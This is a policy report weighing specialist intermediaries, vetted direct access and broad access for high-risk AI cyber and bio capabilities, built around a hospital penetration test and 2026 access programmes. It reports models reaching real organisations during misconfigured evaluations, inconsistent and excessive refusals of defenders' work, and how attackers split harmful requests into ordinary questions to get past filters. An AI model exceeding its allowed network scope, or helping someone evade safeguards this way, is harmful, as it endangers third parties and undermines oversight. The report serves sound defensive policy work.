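# Serving Dangerous AI Capabilities Through Vetted Specialist Intermediaries

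## What routing a capability through an intermediary means

Routing an AI capability through an intermediary means that a small, accountable unit operates the model, while everyone else sends that unit requests and gets back results. The proposal concerns high-risk capabilities, meaning those that could cause serious harm if misused. Most of the discussion is about two examples. One is finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs or sequences of commands that use a flaw to break into a system. The other is expert help with dangerous pathogens.

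AI models already have dangerous capabilities in both cybersecurity and biology. According to *Project Glasswing*, the AI company Anthropic's page on its programme for defenders, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in critical infrastructure. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a study that credited leading models with more tacit knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. Security teams and vaccine researchers have good uses for these capabilities and would lose them if the models were locked away altogether, so the argument is about who should operate the models.

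### The same words from a defender and an attacker

A dual-use capability serves both harmless and harmful ends, and with AI models the same request can often serve either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer may type this to patch the code before release, but a thief who has copied someone else's code may type it too. Wybitul gives the biological example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer might need the answer, and so might someone trying to alter a virus to escape the immune system. The danger of either request depends on who sends it and what they do next, but the model receives only the text of the request.

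The policy in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page for applicants, treats dual-use activity as abuse when the user acts with malicious intent or without authorisation. Intent and authorisation are facts about the world outside the conversation. A user can describe them, but an attacker can type "I run security for a hospital" as easily as a defender can. Wybitul complains that current safety systems get nearly all their context from the user, who can make it up.

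A filter that has only text to go on will therefore refuse some legitimate users (over-refusal) and answer some attackers (under-refusal). Making it stricter or looser mostly trades one error for the other. Wybitul adds that attackers can exploit under-refusal by breaking a plainly harmful question into a series of ordinary ones. A model that would refuse to explain how to hide a virus from the immune system may still answer the question about antibodies. Training the model to resist trick prompts helps little here, because an honest student might ask each of these questions.

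The two remaining ways to do better than a text filter are to bring in facts about the user from outside the chat or to keep the user away from the model.

### Who operates the model, and who sees only the result

The three arrangements that this debate compares differ in who operates the model and who sees only what comes out of it.

A specialist intermediary is a small, accountable unit that operates a high-risk capability for other people and organisations, called requesters. Requesters ask the unit for a piece of work and receive the result, but never use the capability themselves. Under vetted direct access, users operate the capability themselves after someone has verified their identity and purpose, as banks do in know-your-customer checks. Under broad access, anyone may use the model. The developer may or may not add safeguards, meaning refusal training, automatic filters and monitoring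 that stop the model from answering some requests.

Suppose the managers of a regional hospital with a small IT department want to know whether an intruder could get into its network, which carries patient records, test results, and traffic from scanners and infusion pumps. They want a penetration test, which is an authorised attack on their own systems to find the flaws before a criminal does.

If the hospital goes to a specialist intermediary, its IT manager writes a request listing the systems to test, the equipment that nobody may touch while patients depend on it, and the person who has authorised the work. The intermediary's staff check that the hospital controls those systems, then type the prompts themselves. If the model writes a working exploit for the server doctors use to log in from home, only the intermediary's staff see and run it. The hospital receives a report that lists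 the flaws, rates how serious each one is, and gives the patch or settings change that fixes it.

The report is safer than the exploit but can still do harm. A description precise enough to fix a flaw gives a skilled reader a good start on exploiting it, at this hospital or any other that runs the same software and hasn't patched it. The unit also ends up holding a list of every client's weak points, which makes it worth breaking into.

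Under vetted direct access, the hospital's security engineer applies to the developer and shows who she is, where she works and what she wants to do. Once approved, she prompts the model herself, and the exploit it writes is saved on a hospital laptop. She could take it home, lose it to malware or use it against another hospital, and the developer's main protection is monitoring her requests. (For the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.) Health organisations already have this kind of access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists healthcare among the sectors that joined in June 2026, and Anthropic's support page *Real time cyber safeguards* gives authorised penetration tests as a reason to apply for verification.

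A small hospital may well have nobody able to run such a test, in which case it would hire a security firm. If the firm holds the vetted access, it is acting as an intermediary, because the hospital sends it a request and receives a report. The two arrangements then differ only in how many firms hold the capability and how closely they are held to account. The intermediary proposal calls for a few units under close supervision, while a verification programme can approve any number of firms that pass its checks.

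Under broad access, the engineer can use the model directly, and so can anyone else. If the safeguards block exploit writing and work as intended, nobody gets an exploit. The engineer can still get general advice on securing the network, but the safeguards will block her request for proof that a particular flaw would let an intruder in. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on roughly these terms in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, the company diverted some high-risk cybersecurity and biology questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and accepted that some legitimate security work would be diverted too. Without safeguards, the engineer gets her exploit at once, but so does an extortionist in another country who enters the hospital's address.

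### How a forensic laboratory serves other agencies

Most police forces already use an arrangement like the hospital's first option, sending evidence to a laboratory they do not run. One laboratory can serve hundreds of agencies; the North Carolina State Crime Laboratory's *Evidence Guide* (2013) gave its number as over 600, across 100 counties. An officer submits a sealed item with a form that describes the incident and names the analysis needed, and the laboratory decides whether to accept it. The North Carolina laboratory's *Policy and Procedure for Evidence Submissions* (2024) requires the sender to be a certified law enforcement agency and normally requires a search warrant, court order or letter of consent for a phone or computer. In a homicide case, it allows the agency to send ten items at first and five in each later batch for each type of examination. Staff return badly packaged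 items without examining them. The laboratory carries out the examination and chooses the test methods, and agencies agree to let it choose when they submit evidence under the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Crime Laboratory Evidence Submission Manual* (2024). A second expert then reviews the work. The NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Technical Review* (2025) requires this review before almost any forensic biology report goes out, and it bars analysts from reviewing their own cases. The report goes to the agency that asked for it, and the laboratory keeps the record. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* requires a record clear enough for another practitioner to follow the work in the original examiner's absence, and the laboratory must also write down why it rejected any request.

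These steps apply almost exactly to the hospital's request, but the reason for having a laboratory applies less well. Police send evidence away because the work takes skill and equipment and because courts have to be able to trust the result. There is little concern that detectives would misuse a DNA analyser. The record of forensic laboratories is therefore useful evidence on queues, errors and the refusal of requests, but rather weak evidence on whether a central unit can keep a dangerous tool from people who badly want it.

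### From structured access to the restricted releases of 2026

The companies that print DNA to order are a closer match for that second problem. Their product is useful in research but could in principle go into a biological weapon, so they have to screen orders. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses them as a precedent for AI. It defines "structured access" as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system, which the developer designs to prevent the user from using the system harmfully or getting around the restrictions by altering or copying it.

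The argument starts from the fact that a trained model is both information, a file that people can copy and share, and a tool that does work. Publishing only some of the information is a poor way to control the tool, because no partial release gives users enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they were concerned about offensive output. Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code and had everything. Developers also cannot recall information once they publish it. If the file stays on the developer's servers and users reach it through an interface, the developer can decide who uses the model and for what, watch for violations, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI was already doing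 much of this with GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

In most of Shevlane's examples the user still types the prompts, but in one, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at first gave biologists only its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions about the structure of COVID-19, without building an interface through which they could run the model. A specialist intermediary does the same, giving users only the results, whereas structured access ordinarily lets them use a model without getting a copy of it. Shevlane also suggested a central organisation that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who should get which capabilities, and took seriously the objection that all this concentrates power in AI companies.

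In 2026, developers began regularly restricting the release of their most capable cybersecurity models, at first by letting vetted users operate the models themselves. In February OpenAI opened a pilot programme based on identity checks. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI had meanwhile added tiers to its programme, with a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for users who passed the highest level of checks.

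In August, Anthropic moved towards giving users only a model's results. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it argued, without giving figures, that the risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly and much lower when they can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert. It then put Mythos 5 behind its own scanning product, Claude Security, which checks a customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. It also began work with partners to run the model inside security products that hospitals and utilities already use. These would matter more to a hospital that buys most of its software, since it has little code of its own to scan. The user of such a product gets a list of patches and has no way to ask for an exploit. The product is a kind of intermediary, but it separates the user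 from the model through a software interface, without a specialist to weigh each request as a forensic examiner would.

The same August announcement also widened vetted direct access, and by then Fable 5 was on general release with its blocks in place. Real programmes mix these arrangements, sometimes for a single model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. The public uses it with safeguards as Fable, vetted organisations use it as Mythos, and Claude Security customers receive its findings without operating it. A developer can therefore choose an arrangement for each capability instead of one for the whole model. The choice is hardest for capabilities like exploit writing, where requests from defenders and attackers look alike.

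### Where the positions part

Supporters of the three arrangements mostly agree that the capabilities are dangerous and that defenders need them, but they disagree about how people and institutions would behave. Most of that disagreement can be expressed as questions about the hospital.

If only a few people can write exploits with the model, does misuse fall, or does the danger move to insiders who abuse their authorised access? Would a specialist reading the hospital's request spot a forgery more reliably than an identity check or an automatic filter, and would a second reader catch the specialist's mistakes? How many weeks would the hospital wait for its test, and what might attackers do to the hospital in the meantime? If the wait is long, will its engineer find a workaround, perhaps an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter? Can a government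 enforce limits on something as easy to copy as software?

The case for building a new institution to guard a capability is far stronger if the developer's lead will last for years. If other developers will have the same capability within a few months, and some will publish it, the institution may open too late to be useful. Someone also has to choose the intermediaries, hear complaints from clients they turn away, such as hospitals, and check how they use what they learn about their clients. It is far from obvious that the company selling the model should do this.

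## The case for a few specialist units that do the work for others

An identity check controls who may use a model, but it does little to control what happens to an exploit once the model has written it. Each additional approved user adds another laptop that may hold attack code, another password to steal and another person who may later have a grudge or a debt. Supporters of specialist intermediaries therefore want to keep the number of people with access small. If five units run the model, an inspector can visit all five, vet their staff and read their logs, which nobody could do for tens of thousands of independent researchers.

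Many defenders also couldn't do much with direct access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how AI developers should share cybersecurity capabilities, counts healthcare facilities, schools and water utilities among the "target-rich, cyber-poor". Attackers often target these organizations, which struggle to pay for even basic security tools. A specialist unit would supply people who know how to use the model.

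Using these models well takes a good deal of knowledge. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes how engineers at the internet infrastructure company first asked an ordinary coding agent to find flaws in their software. They estimated that one session could usefully cover about 0.1% of a 100,000-line codebase. They then built a harness, software that divides the work among many copies of a model. Around fifty agents at a time each look for one kind of flaw in one place, other agents try to disprove the findings, and others check whether an outsider could reach the flaw. A specialist unit could build such a harness once and use it for every client.

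An outside unit would still need help from its clients, though. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a harness may carry over from one project to the next, but the system around it for sorting, tracking and fixing bugs has to fit each project's code. Mozilla needed constant exchanges between the people running the model and the engineers receiving the bugs. A small hospital may have nobody who can give an outside unit that kind of help.

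Cloudflare's experience also counts against relying on the model's own refusals. The company used a version of Mythos Preview without the extra safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. The model still refused some work, but inconsistently. It refused to look for flaws in one project, then did so after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. Cloudflare concluded that any such model needs added safeguards before general release. This supports having a barrier outside the model, which could be a human specialist or a better filter.

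A specialist may be better than a filter at catching an attacker who breaks a harmful job into ordinary-looking questions. A specialist who keeps one file per requester and has asked what the whole job is for can read the pieces together. This works only if the units share their records, since an attacker could otherwise take each piece to a different unit.

### From "promote access" to "deny by default"

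*Asymmetry by Design* calls its approach differential access, which means deciding who gets which AI capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The first of its three policies, "promote access", suits low-risk capabilities and can include publishing the model openly or paying defenders to adopt it. The second, "manage access", sorts users into tiers. The maker of a major operating system might get the full model with minimal safeguards, while a small security firm could use the model to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary model with its safeguards on.

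"Deny by default" gives access to only a select few. The report reserves it for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a poorly funded gang the powers of a state, or one that finds and exploits flaws so fast that the usual process of privately reporting and fixing them breaks down. Even then, the report argues that defenders should benefit. It warns that if a developer locked the model away, an "offensive overhang" could build up: a hostile state might develop or steal the same capability and use it on organisations that had no chance to prepare.

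To choose a policy, a developer scores the model in each area of cybersecurity, from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state, and uses the highest score. The developer then rates possible users on their maturity (how well they protect themselves and how easily they can adopt new tools) and their criticality (how much depends on them). Many people depend on the hospital and its own protection is weak, so it needs the capability more than most users do but would struggle to keep it secure.

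Under the report's Scheme D, "High-Capability Adversarial Testing as a Service", the model's owner, perhaps a government, lets very few people operate the model and has them do two kinds of work for others. They can warn a software maker when the model finds a flaw in its product. They can also simulate the kind of attack a hostile state might mount on a client's systems, which shows the client the gaps in its defences without giving it access to the model. Such a simulation can take human experts weeks or months, and few people have the skill, so a model that did most of the work could make it available to many more organisations.

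Scheme D's first clients would be what the report calls keystone defenders, such as Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, whose products protect or run on a vast number of other people's machines. Serving individual hospitals would extend the scheme beyond such defenders, since there are far more hospitals than operating-system makers, and a flaw in one hospital's network matters mostly to that hospital and its patients. For critical organisations with little expertise, the report mainly recommends working through the security firms and equipment makers that already supply them.

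The authors concede that Scheme D would have serious drawbacks. A realistic attack may require the operator to enter a client's most sensitive systems, which puts privacy, trade secrets and safety at risk. For the hospital, that means letting strangers into a network that carries patient records. The client may also learn less than it hoped, because the operator may have to keep its attack techniques secret and share only redacted lessons.

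If a government runs the service, clients may worry that its intelligence agencies will keep the flaws for their own use, or that its regulators will hold them liable for defects. The report cites EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency kept secret and used from at least 2012 until it became public in 2017. Scheme D also lets the operator limit disclosure where a flaw is hard to fix or national security is at stake, so a client could never be sure that it knew about every flaw the operator had found.

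A company running the service alone may have little reason to pay the set-up costs. If it recovers them through its prices, the organisations that most need the service may be unable to afford it. A publicly funded unit with no ties to the intelligence services would attract less suspicion and charge less, but it would still need access to its clients' systems.

### A hospital's request, from intake to audit

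A unit that combined Scheme D with the paperwork of a forensic laboratory would handle the hospital's request roughly as follows.

The unit gives the hospital's written request a number before anyone judges it. Even a refused request therefore stays on record, and the requester can't quietly take the same job to another unit.

Next the hospital proves its authority over the target. A letterhead is easy to forge, so the unit calls back on a number it has found itself and asks the hospital's technicians to place a code chosen by the unit on the server. Only someone who controls the server can do that. A senior manager signs the authorisation, and if an outside company hosts the patient-record system, that company has to sign too. These checks stop an extortionist posing as the hospital, and they stop an honest manager from approving an attack on machines that belong to somebody else.

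Then both sides agree on the scope. They turn the hospital's list of systems into exact network addresses, pick hours when the wards are quiet and decide who can stop the test. These limits are mainly meant to keep the test from harming a patient or spreading into a neighbouring network, but a narrow scope probably also improves the work. Cloudflare got better findings when it asked the model to look for one kind of flaw in one function than when it asked for vulnerabilities in general.

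A specialist now reads the whole request and decides whether the job makes sense. If the paperwork is in order but the hospital wants an exploit that spreads by itself between machines, the specialist should ask why, because testing a login server doesn't require one. A second specialist, who has had no dealings with the client, must also approve, so that a corrupt or careless employee can't push through a false job alone.

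The unit runs the model on isolated machines that can reach only the agreed addresses. Software records every prompt and action, and a staff member watches and can stop the test. The isolation keeps the exploit inside the unit and keeps the model from reaching systems outside the test. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models reached real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, which the company disclosed in July. TNW takes this as an argument for handing out results instead of access. But a badly configured test can go wrong without a malicious user, and an intermediary that runs many tests will have many chances to make the same mistake.

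Before anything goes back to the hospital, a reviewer removes the working exploit and anything the unit has learnt about other organisations. If the flaw is in a commercial product, the unit also warns the maker, because other hospitals will have the same flaw. Filtering keeps the most dangerous part of the output from spreading, but it makes the result less useful to the client. Cloudflare's engineers found that a working proof saved them much of the time they would have spent wondering whether a flaw was real.

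Mozilla's engineers generally have the model write a small test that triggers a bug, rather than building a full exploit to learn whether an attacker could use it. They treat certain kinds of crash as dangerous enough to fix. As a compromise, a unit could often give its client a test like this and keep the exploit. The test would still help a skilled attacker, though much less than finished attack code.

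The unit encrypts the report and sends it to the person named at intake, to guard against a list of the hospital's weak points landing in the wrong inbox. The report lists the most urgent repairs first. Once the hospital has made the repairs, the unit repeats the test in case a patch hasn't worked.

Throughout, the unit keeps a log, which its staff can't alter, of who asked, who approved, what the model did and what the unit sent out. Every run of the model has to match a request number, so an employee who uses it for private purposes leaves a run with no matching request. Months later, an outside auditor compares the model's usage records with the case files, reads a sample of approvals and refusals, and checks that the unit has deleted client data it no longer needs. The audit is meant to catch what the daily routine misses, especially staff who have begun to approve requests without reading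 them.

### What research-data enclaves already do

Medical researchers in England already work in a similar way. OpenSAFELY, a platform from the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, lets them query family doctors' records without seeing any patient's record. ARC Oxford and Thames Valley's *Unlocking the value of health data in the midst of a pandemic* reports that the platform covers around 58 million people and has 84 projects.

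Researchers write their analysis code on their own computers, using dummy data, and submit it to OpenSAFELY, which runs it on the real records inside a secure environment where they can look at summary tables and graphs (Bennett Institute, 2025). A public dashboard shows every job, who requested it and what it did. NHS England must approve each user and project beforehand. According to the Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), applicants must explain their questions, their methods, the results they expect and why they need the platform.

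The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes how two checkers review any table a researcher wants to take out, say for a paper. Both have trained for the job and passed an exam. Each marks every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and nothing leaves until both approve. Most checks take less than half an hour, and most requests have taken less than seven days.

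OpenSAFELY is good evidence that outsiders can do useful work with data they may not hold, and that a second reader need not be expensive. Two of its practices would suit an AI intermediary. Just as OpenSAFELY's researchers test their code on dummy data, the unit could rehearse on a copy of the hospital's server before touching the real one. Researchers can also view results inside the secure environment that they may not take away, and the hospital's engineer could similarly watch the exploit work on the unit's screen without receiving a copy.

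But OpenSAFELY's checkers have an easier task than the intermediary's staff would. They look for a known hazard, a figure that might identify somebody, and can often have it removed without spoiling the finding, whereas the dangerous detail in a security report may be the finding itself. The checkers also never see the raw records, while the people who run an exploit-writing model necessarily see the exploits. And OpenSAFELY earns much of its trust by publishing its job log and its users' code. A unit that announced which hospital was having which server tested would help attackers, so it would have to publish late or rely on auditors.

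### Project Glasswing as a partial case

Project Glasswing restricted a dangerous model, Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations, but these were the same organisations that wanted the work done. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners operate the model themselves and may use it to look for flaws in code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure individual devices and carry out penetration tests.

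Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

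The nearest match in *Asymmetry by Design* is Scheme C, in which a small group of keystone defenders get the model early and use it to repair their own products. For the people who rely on those products, though, the defenders act much like an intermediary. When a partner fixes its operating system, a hospital that uses it receives the repair in a routine update, and nobody at the hospital needs access to Mythos.

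Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare ran the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories and found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team judged the model's false alarm rate to be better than that of human testers.

Mozilla, which tested an early version of the model, has published the most detail. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it announced fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, compared with 22 that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found for Firefox 148. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug, but an attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs to take over the browser. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs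 in all, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

The restricted model accounts for only part of this. Mozilla had already built its harness around public models, and its monthly fixes had reached 60 to 70 in February and March. Cloudflare found that other leading models caught a fair number of the same bugs in its code, but unlike Mythos Preview, they couldn't join several small flaws into one working attack. Public models can therefore do much of the search for flaws, which would leave the specialist unit with the smaller job of proving which flaws an attacker could exploit, and how.

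Alongside its partners' work, Anthropic took an approach much closer to Scheme D by running Mythos Preview itself on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers didn't need access to the model. By May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the more serious ones and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Maintainers normally received a report only after a check like this, though some asked for the raw findings.

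Those figures are reasonable evidence that the filtering step is useful. Without the checks, volunteers who were already short of time would have had to work out which of the alarming reports were false or overstated. However, Anthropic started this work on its own initiative, so it didn't have to judge a stranger's request or detect forged proof of authority. The work therefore shows how well a central operator can find and check flaws, but provides very little evidence about whether one can tell good clients from bad.

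Finding flaws also did not get them fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported one researcher's count of only 217 fixes after seven months, which is too low to include all of Mozilla's. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. TNW observed that credits for using a model help only projects that already have people to run it. The small hospital lacks such people too, which is one of the better arguments for sending specialists.

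Glasswing had another gap that an intermediary could fill. Better software does not correct a hospital's own bad settings. *Asymmetry by Design* lists five attacks or campaigns against infrastructure, and misconfiguration was all or most of the problem in each. In 2021, intruders got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through remote access that lacked a second login check, without exploiting any major software flaw. A penetration test of the company's network might have caught that, but so might a competent auditor with a checklist, who would need no high-risk capability.

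The expansion in June brought the total to roughly 200 organisations. The newcomers came from more than 15 countries, and Anthropic made each of them meet security requirements before getting access. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Critics have questioned how Anthropic chose the partners, and there have been reports of unauthorised use of Mythos.

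Anthropic never presented 200 as enough. In its June announcement, it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. On 6 October, it said that Glasswing's members would move into one tier of a larger verification programme, in which security professionals apply for the level of access that suits their work.

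## The case for checking many users and giving each direct access

A few specialist units could not do the work of everyone who has a good use for these models. Tens of thousands of people defend networks, maintain widely used software or study pathogens. Supporters of vetted direct access would check these people and let them use the models themselves. In April 2026, when Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its own programme. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" among defenders.

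The results of Project Glasswing give this argument some support. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), partners who ran the model themselves found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software, which is closer to how a central unit would work, found 5,500 between April and October. This is a rough comparison because it compares a large group of organisations, many with their own engineers, with one company, and the partners' total comes from a survey of only some of them. Still, a central unit would need many staff to replace the people its clients already employ.

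Much of the work is also hard to specify in a request to an intermediary, because each question depends on the previous answer. An engineer investigating a break-in asks the model what a suspicious file does, searches the affected machine for the traces the model describes, and then asks about what she finds. A virologist whose experiment has failed works similarly. The hospital's penetration test, by contrast, suits an intermediary because both sides can agree on the job beforehand.

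Supporters also argue that a developer can learn more about a dual-use request from the user's identity than from the wording. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 100 people who ask for a working exploit is an attacker, and that attackers and defenders phrase the request alike, so the developer can't tell them apart by reading it. If an identity check passes 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, about one in 1,800 of the people who pass is an attacker. A criminal who already works at a security firm would pass almost any check, but even a poor check would help. If it let through half the attackers, they would still make up only about one in 180 of the people who pass.

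In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul turned this idea into a general framework. The developer sorts the model's possible answers into categories by subject and danger, and decides what a user must prove to receive answers in each category. An automatic classifier assigns each answer to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. A verified virologist could then get the answer about viral surface proteins but no exploits. The framework also makes it harder to get help with a harmful job by splitting it into ordinary-looking questions, because an unverified user gets no answer to any question that falls into a restricted category. The same rule also blocks honest users who aren't verified, such as students.

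Wybitul leaves verification as an open problem. A university email address is easy to check, but both a first-year student and the head of a virology laboratory have one. Somebody has to decide what proof is enough for each category, who checks it and how often to recheck it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to settle these questions for cybersecurity, and their answers differ in some important details.

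### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI's February pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, had identity checks and an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed a more permissive model. Approved users still had to obey rules against stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI stated its principle that capabilities should reach defenders broadly but "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

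By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for code that exploits the flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a program that detects affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but declines to test it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialised testing, builds the attack and tries it on the practice server.

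The higher level mainly gave users more permission. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and had trained it chiefly to refuse fewer security tasks. The example also shows that an identity check does not establish a user's authorization to attack a particular target. The request for a live test names a website but includes no proof of that authorization. OpenAI can verify the user beforehand and watch for misuse afterwards, but it depends heavily on the user's word that the attack is authorized.

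In August the company divided the programme, by then part of a wider project called Daybreak, into two tiers (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that patches work, and individuals may apply. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, and normally only organisations can get it. Members of Red can use models trained specially for cybersecurity, but they need further approval for the newest, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that only a few customers would have it at first, because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks. OpenAI has also tried to build some of the control into the model, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that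 researchers set.

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone. Organisations go through a "Know Your Business" check run by Persona, an identity-verification company, and OpenAI then reviews whether they are eligible and suitable. OpenAI judges eligibility for Red separately. Even after approval, the reduced refusals stay off until the organisation turns them on for particular staff or projects. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from an approved network address.

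It is less clear how much the lower tier, Blue, gives its members. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's figures for a set of requests that defenders make when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. Blue access made almost no difference on these requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the Red tier, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The set presumably leaned towards riskier requests, since Blue is meant to help with a good deal of ordinary defensive work.

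Blue also keeps ordinary safeguards on several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Independent researchers can normally apply only for Blue, so they get fewer refusals on older models but no access to the special models. OpenAI has opened the lower tier to a great many people while reserving most of the high-risk capability for approved organisations.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) says that the company's public models have conservative safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. The October programme lifts some of the blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has checked. It merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme that gave vetted security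 teams reduced safeguards on less capable models.

All three tiers include Mythos models, so members of the lowest tier can use Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, but with more of its safeguards on. The table is based on the terms in Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it permits | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | None by default |
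| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, imitating a known attacker | 75 per organisation |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | 25 per organisation |

To get Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. The organisation also attests that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require a login method that a fake website can't capture.

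Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence that they already do this work. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with suitable certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. The tier also requires background checks on staff, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on where its machines can connect. The organisation itself attests to these controls, which is much weaker than having an inspector confirm them.

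Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test such systems and list what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators only need to defend their systems. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

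Some activities stay off limits at every level, including mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with pathogens. This resembles Wybitul's idea of a separate credential for each kind of content.

Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, and by default people review the activity that its automatic systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without Anthropic storing their data. Such an exemption protects a bank's secrets, for example, but leaves investigators with much less data to examine if one of the bank's testers misuses their access.

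The company can also turn down applicants whose identity isn't in doubt. The first October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic also promises more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since those organisations might pass the capabilities on. These judgements go well beyond a know-your-customer check and give the developer a lot of discretion over who counts as a defender.

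### Where the hospital's application leads

The hospital's engineer could reasonably apply for Defense Access, which would let her use a Mythos model to analyse malware from an infected machine or check whether a reported flaw is real. It would not cover the penetration test her managers want, which needs Red Team Access.

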